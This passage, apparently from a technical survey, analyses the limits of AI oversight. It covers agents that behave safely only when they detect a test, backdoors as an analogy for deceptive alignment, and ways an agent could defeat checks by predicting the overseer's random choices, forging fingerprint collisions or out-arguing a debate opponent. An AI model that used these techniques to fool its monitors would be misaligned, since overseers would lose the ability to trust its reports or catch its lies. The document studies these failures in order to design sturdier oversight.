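The same argument limits an overseer with less memory than the agent. Suppose a checker is right about every program that uses up to $m$ bits of memory. The program written against it needs enough memory to run the checker, plus an amount proportional to the length of the checker's code. If the total were $m$ bits or less, the checker would have to judge this program too, and would get it wrong. So a checker that is much smaller than the programs it judges cannot be right about all of them.

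Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so if an agent writes code for the overseer to approve and knows how the overseer checks it.

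Nayebi also shows that an overseer can check an agent for violations over a limited horizon. The overseer picks a number of steps $H$, simulates the agent for that long many times, and approves it if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. This takes randomized polynomial time, so it is fast and has only a small chance of error. The overseer needs the agent's code, an accurate simulation of its surroundings and a test that recognises violations. $H$ must also be at most polynomial in the length of the description of the agent and its surroundings.

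However, the proof establishes less than Nayebi's proposition that the method decides whether the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero. An agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would almost always pass. A different threshold would not help. Suppose an agent draws random bits and commits a violation exactly when they satisfy a given logical formula. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so the proposition would give a fast randomized way to recognise formulas with no solution, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

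Repeated simulation can distinguish agents that never misbehave within the horizon from agents that often misbehave. If an agent misbehaves in at least half of all runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in twenty runs is below one in a million. Ruling out rare failures this way is as hard as it is with any other random testing.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

More test runs don't help if the agent behaves differently when somebody is testing it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) imagines two agents that behave identically in every situation the tests contain, though one is unsafe in other situations. Any given set of test results is as likely from one agent as from the other, so no rule based on those results can tell them apart. This is weak as a theorem because it assumes that such a pair of agents exists, which is nearly the conclusion.

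A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. Agents cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always beside the lava in tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

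Suppose an overseer starts out 90% confident that an agent is safe everywhere, and assigns a 9% chance that it is openly unsafe and a 1% chance that it is safe only in tests. A long series of clean tests rules out the openly unsafe agent. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the other two possibilities stay at 90 to 1 however long the testing goes on, so the chance that the agent is safe only in tests ends up at 1.1%. That figure depends on the overseer's starting beliefs, which have to come from something other than the tests, such as knowledge of how the agent was trained.

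Evidence about the agent's internal workings could change the odds. Suppose a measurement of internal activity raises an alarm for 80% of agents that are safe only in tests and for 5% of agents that are safe everywhere. If there is no alarm, the probability that the agent is safe only in tests falls from 1.1% to about 0.23%. Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluations should include such measurements, but does not claim that current tools are good enough for firm guarantees. The overseer also has to know how often the alarm is raised for each kind of agent, and it may have no confirmed examples of agents that are safe only in tests.

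Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Let $I$ be the information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, with tests and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If each grid either has guardrails or lacks them, $I$ is about 0.22 in the lava example, and the bound allows a difference of up to 0.66. To guarantee a difference below 0.01, the overseer would have to reduce $I$ to 0.00005. It would also have to account for every clue the agent can use, including clues the overseer cannot detect.

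A language model can learn to respond differently when its instructions announce an evaluation, if its training examples reward doing so. Santos-Grueiro showed this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, using ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output one label when the instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not. It then chose the right label for every new question, but when the instructions were reworded it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro offers the experiment as a reply to the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so is unlikely to produce an agent that switches between tests and real use. However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether training for safe behaviour would produce such an agent.

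### Recognising a tampered function

A defender who sees a function's code and a suspicious input has more information than test results alone provide. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when this is enough to tell whether the input triggers a backdoor, which is a change that makes a function misbehave on a secret "trigger" input and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. They model the problem as a game with four steps.

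1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of yes-or-no functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a tampered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and $x^*$, and has to say which. It can read the function's full description and evaluate it on further random inputs.

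The trigger has to be random for the defender to have a chance. An attacker that could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and treat either one as the original.

If the defender has unlimited computation, its best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that this chance is 1 minus an amount proportional to $d\varepsilon$, or 1/2 if that is larger.

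The defender wins by learning the function from scratch. It draws a random sample of the function's answers, learns from them, and predicts the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and reports tampering if the majority prediction disagrees with the function it received. Suppose $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. With samples of about 200,000 answers, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Most of the predictions therefore reflect the original function, and by the bounds in the proof the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

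If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/d$, the attacker can take $d$ inputs on which functions in the class can give any pattern of answers, and change the answer on one of them. The changed function is as ordinary a member of the class as the original, so the defender cannot detect the change.

Learning in this way can take exponential time. But if a class can be learned from examples in polynomial time, a polynomial-time defender can use the same strategy whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The defender can also win easily when the class cannot be learned efficiently. In a class of random functions, for example, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy to choose.

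Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random. A leaf $k$ steps down receives a fraction $1/2^k$ of the inputs, so fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more steps down. If the trigger reaches a leaf $a$ steps down in $f$ and $b$ steps down in $f^*$, the trees disagree on at least a fraction

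$$\frac{1}{2^{a+b}}$$

of all inputs. With $\varepsilon=1/2^{60}$, $a+b$ must be at least 60. Since the trigger is random, $a$ is almost certainly below 30, so $b$ must be above 30. The defender only has to follow the input down the tree once and report tampering if the path has 30 or more steps.

For richer classes, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some tampering escapes detection by every efficient defender and, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), that some efficient filters for harmful requests must also fail. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits in which every chain of steps is short. They also know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

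### Help from an untrusted system

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* modifies the game so that the defender can question a much stronger AI that may lie. In the post's setup, a person wants a fast imitation $f$ of some function $g$, such as human judgement. The AI supplies $f$, which may be wrong at an input $x^*$ drawn uniformly at random. The person has polynomial time and can learn the true value of $g$ on a random sample before using $f$.

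Far too many functions in the class match $g$ on the sample for the person to list, but if the sample is large enough, all of them are probably close to $g$. Before the person accepts $f(x)$ for a new input $x$, the AI has to give an interactive proof that a large share of these functions agree with $f$ at $x$. The person can check this proof without counting the functions. At $x^*$, nearly all the functions probably agree with $g$ and therefore disagree with $f$, so even a dishonest AI is very unlikely to pass the check. On most other inputs, an honest AI can prove its claim.

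This works for circuits of any fixed polynomial size, including those that can defeat an unaided defender. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the person has both the AI's help and true values of $g$, neither of which the original game provides. But the method may need many true values. If it takes a million bits to describe a function in the class, the person needs about 69 million true values to make sure that every remaining function is wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

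The post acknowledges that the AI would have to do extremely hard computations and keep supplying proofs after deployment. The result also covers only one bad input, and the AI may not choose which input that is.

### Training as the attacker

An overseer usually faces one system from a known training process, and possibly no one has tampered with it. Großmann lists further results that also may not apply to such a system. For example, verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, and for one idealised kind of transformer it is harder still. He notes that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

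The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses whether the game is relevant when there is no human attacker. Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In the analogy, the training process takes the attacker's place, and the trigger is any sign that training is over. If the deceptive system often differed from an honest one during training, training would correct it. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, the case where a defender with unlimited computation wins.

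But ARC doubts that the defender's strategy would work on a deceptive system. The trigger would not be random, since the system would reason about whether it was still in training. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, in which case the majority vote would reproduce the deceptive behaviour.

ARC accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the tampering in the cryptographic result. But it argues that people still cannot read most of what goes on inside trained networks, so an overseer should treat hidden misbehaviour as a practical possibility. Watching the training process, as ARC proposes, would also give the overseer an advantage that the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic case, a defender who knew the attacker's secrets could easily detect the tampering. ARC suggests studying versions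 of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker has limited computation.

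## What the overseer must assume about the agent's limits

A defender against backdoors may do better if the attacker has limited computation, and many other oversight methods need some limit on the agent. An overseer can measure how much hardware an agent runs on, but what the agent can do with it is harder to know, because that depends on which fast algorithms exist and which of them the agent has found.

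### A claim the overseer cannot check

An agent can commit to a long list of answers by sending a short fingerprint of it, but this works only if the agent can't find two lists with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist because there are far more lists than fingerprints, and for any pair there is a short, fast program that prints it. It is therefore false that no fast program produces a matching pair. The overseer has to assume that the agent doesn't have such a program, which is an assumption about what the agent knows.

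Cryptographers get around this by drawing the fingerprint function at random from a large family. If the overseer draws it after the agent's training, the agent cannot have a pair ready. The overseer then relies on the claim that every program within certain limits of size and time fails on nearly all the functions in the family. This is a logical claim, so reasoning alone could settle it, but there are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, too many for the overseer to try. One working program would refute the claim, but an agent that has one gains by keeping it secret.

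A logical inductor would eventually judge such claims correctly. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that no program of at most $n$ bits breaks this scheme for $n$-bit fingerprints within $n^3$ steps. Trying every program would in principle settle each $\varphi_n$, so if all of them are true, they are theorems, and the probability the inductor assigns to $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 1. But the overseer needs an answer today for one particular length, and the theory gives no date by which the inductor's probability is reliable.

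The overseer's failure to solve a problem is only weak evidence that the agent can't solve it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that they had tried and failed to speed up certain matrix calculations by skipping unneeded steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, then found a version of the idea that works.

Oversight methods differ in how much the overseer must assume about the agent's limits. Some work even if the agent has unlimited computation. Others need only an opponent with computation comparable to the agent's, and still others require a particular problem to be hard for the agent.

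### Random checks against an unlimited agent

Rewindable proofs work no matter how much the agent can compute, because computing power does not help it guess which entries the overseer will check. But they work only if the computation is robust and the agent has no hidden memory. If changing 0.1% of the answers is enough to reverse the output, an overseer who makes 77 checks will miss the lie about 93% of the time.

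The overseer's choices must also be truly random. Many computers use a pseudorandom generator, and a strong agent might work out its seed from earlier outputs. It could then answer truthfully wherever the overseer is going to look and lie everywhere else. A check that seemed to assume nothing about the agent's computing power would then depend on the agent being unable to predict the generator. The overseer can avoid this by tossing coins, and picking 80 entries from a list of 67 million takes only 2,080 tosses.

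Prediction is just as damaging in the interactive proof that turns logic into arithmetic. In the earlier example, the overseer caught a false claim of four satisfying assignments by testing the prover's line at $x=5$, where the right value was 6. A prover that knew the overseer would pick 5 could have sent

$$\frac{8x+14}{9},$$

which gives 6 at $x=5$ and whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the required 4.

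When the overseer's choices are unpredictable, this kind of proof even benefits from faster algorithms. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) studies a prover that claims to have counted the satisfying assignments of a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of up to three variables each. The overseer does its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^n$ and accepts a false count with probability at most $3m/p$, which is below $10^{-27}$ for 100 variables and 400 clauses. Goenka and Jhanwar show that counting algorithms from 2026 let an honest prover work faster on large formulas with few clauses per variable, without changing the overseer's work or its protection against lies.

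### Debate against a comparable opponent

In debate with probability estimates, no particular problem has to be hard. Bob, the estimator, may need to be larger than Alice, but if both learn a faster way to factor numbers, neither gains an advantage.

The guarantee fails if Alice can locate a flaw and Bob cannot. In the earlier example with one false subclaim among ten, she picks the false one and says that Bob's estimate of 90% is too high. If a person judges that subclaim immediately, she earns 0.9, whereas an honest and competent Alice is guaranteed only 1/4 in a debate with one level of subclaims and $\rho=2$. Training would then reward Alice for having more computation than Bob, whether or not her answers were right.

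If an overseer compares the two systems on problems with known answers, it measures only the abilities that the agent chooses to show. The comparison would not reveal an algorithm that the agent has kept hidden.

### Cryptographic proofs and a hard problem

If the agent can produce lists with the same fingerprint at will, it can defeat the fingerprint protocol of Chen and colleagues. The agent proves that one list leads to a false output, then answers the overseer's random checks with true entries from other lists that share the fingerprint. All 40 checks succeed, as would 40,000, so the overseer sees a valid proof and no sign that anything is wrong.

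Guan and colleagues note that the proof systems used in practice, mainly in blockchains, also rest on unproved assumptions. Some are standard, such as the assumption that it is hard to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Designers chose others because they make the systems faster. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to rely on such assumptions when overseeing AI, because AI systems have begun to refute conjectures of this kind.

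### The hardness assumptions that failed in 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and researchers based many other results on the hypotheses that nobody ever would. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in October 2026 with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. They simplified and strengthened the method Claude had found, and Claude checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

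Both problems reduce to a third, which is to decide for every connection in a sparse network whether it is part of a triangle. A reduction turns any fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. Researchers had built these reductions to show that the triangle problem must be hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many considered it among the most reliably hard problems in the field. When researchers later found a faster method for one version of it, the same reductions gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

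The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell in the same month. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses have three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it with algorithms that take

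$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that the result has a formal proof in Lean. By November, other researchers treated the hypothesis as false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out running times of $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for formulas of length $L$, for every constant $\varepsilon>0$.

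Guan and colleagues also cite a preprint that uses the new algorithms to attack the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which many digital signatures depend. The attack takes subexponential time, but that alone does not make it practical against the curves in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

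The statement doesn't specify an algorithm or running times, so outsiders cannot tell how close the weaknesses are to a practical attack. The companies know something about which problems are hard that an outside overseer does not, which is the situation described at the start of this section. Since the weaknesses are old, anyone who discovered them earlier could have used them while everyone else trusted the cryptography.

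### Refuted conjectures and lost guarantees

The new 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of $n^{0.0008}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is less than 2% for a billion numbers, and the running time would halve only at about $10^{376}$ numbers. A guarantee that assumed an agent needs about $n^2$ steps to solve 3SUM is therefore still almost as good at any input size an overseer could use.

The 3-SAT algorithms are even further from practical use. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, which is no saving. It is 0.66 for $2^{100}$ variables and 0.13 for $2^{10000}$. Majdoddin (2026) calculated in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* when an improved version would overtake the best older methods. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, this happens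 at about $2^{420}$ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Better engineering would not close this gap. Majdoddin proves that a broad class of algorithms, which includes Anthropic's, cannot beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. But an algorithm built on a different idea could still be fast, and OpenAI's is already outside this class.

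Many theoretical results also hold with small changes. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that no algorithm can find a route through every point of a planar network of $n$ points in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps. Brunner and colleagues show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out $2^{n^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ steps for every constant $\varepsilon>0$. Other results no longer hold. One concerns the problem of turning a network into separate, fully connected groups by changing at most $k$ connections. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had seemed to rule out any algorithm for this problem whose running time grows more slowly than $c^k$ for every $c>1$, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one.

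With a good 256-bit fingerprint, finding a matching pair takes about $2^{128}$ steps, which is about 275 billion times as many as an agent limited to $2^{90}$ steps can run. If the exponent fell by the same proportion as for 3SUM, the attack would still take about 265 billion times too many steps. But an efficient attack, such as one that takes $n^3$ steps on $n$-bit fingerprints, would break a 256-bit fingerprint in under 17 million steps. To make that attack take $2^{90}$ steps, the overseer would need fingerprints of about a billion bits, which could be longer than the list.

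### Giving hardness a probability

An overseer might start from how long a problem has resisted attack. If a conjecture has survived $N$ years and we begin with no idea of its yearly chance of falling, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it falls within the next $m$ years as

$$\frac{m}{N+m+1}.$$

At the start of 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had gone 26 years without being disproved, so under the rule the chance that it would be disproved that year was 1/28, or about 4%.

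That figure assumes that people keep searching at the same rate. If AI systems did ten years' worth of searching in one year, the chance would be 10/37, or 27%. With a hundred years' worth, it would be 79%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to convert machine effort into years of human effort. But the Claude model that refuted the hypothesis produced only 14 million tokens (word fragments) to do it, which suggests that the long record of human failure was weak evidence of how hard the task was for that model. An overseer should count attempts by systems like the agent, and there may be few such attempts.

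The overseer needs the probability of a practical attack, and a conjecture can be refuted without one. None of the algorithms that refuted the 3SUM, shortest-paths and exponential-time hypotheses threatens a guarantee at practical input sizes. An overseer that gave cryptography the same chance of failing as conjectures about running-time exponents would therefore be too pessimistic. But the record of conjectures provides little evidence about attacks that their discoverers keep secret.

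Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a practical attack exists, and that nine in ten such attacks would become public. If it hears of none, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If discoverers publish only half of the attacks they find, it falls only to 2.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to withhold their methods, but withholding them makes the absence of published attacks weaker evidence that none exist. If an agent gains from being trusted, its report that it tried to break a scheme and failed is weaker evidence still.

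Hardness assumptions can also fail together. An overseer can ask for two fingerprints from different functions, so that a dishonest prover must match both. If each function has a 5% chance of being breakable and the chances are independent, the risk that both are breakable is 0.25%. If one discovery would break both, the risk is 5%. Known reductions between problems reveal some of these links, but an agent unusually good at inventing algorithms could break two functions that have nothing else in common.

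These probabilities hold only for problems the agent did not choose. If the agent recommends the fingerprint function, it can recommend one it knows how to break, just as it could ask only about digits of π that are 7s. The overseer should choose the function and the fingerprint's length.

### Choosing a method

If there is a 2% chance that the agent can break the fingerprint, and a lie otherwise escapes the checks with probability one in a million, a false claim can pass with probability up to about 2%. Further checks barely change this. If the overseer runs the agent on its own machine and the computation is robust, it does better to switch to rewinding. It then has to estimate the chance that the agent has hidden memory, but it can investigate that without knowing which algorithms the agent has discovered.

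When the overseer relies on a hard problem, how long the problem must stay hard depends on the kind of check. In a live exchange, the agent must find matching lists before the exchange ends, and an attack it discovers later cannot make the overseer's earlier acceptance wrong. But a signed record that people will consult for twenty years must withstand every attack discovered in that time, unless somebody signs it again under a new scheme. The overseer should therefore prefer live checks to stored proofs, and build systems that let it replace the underlying problem quickly.

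For fragile computations, such as judging a contract with one bad clause, the overseer can choose between signed human answers and a debate. Signed answers rely on a signature scheme that the agent cannot break, while a debate relies on an opponent able to find the bad clause. If the overseer requires both, the agent has to forge signatures and also defeat the opponent. The overseer should not multiply the two probabilities of failure as if they were independent, because an agent far stronger than expected might do both.
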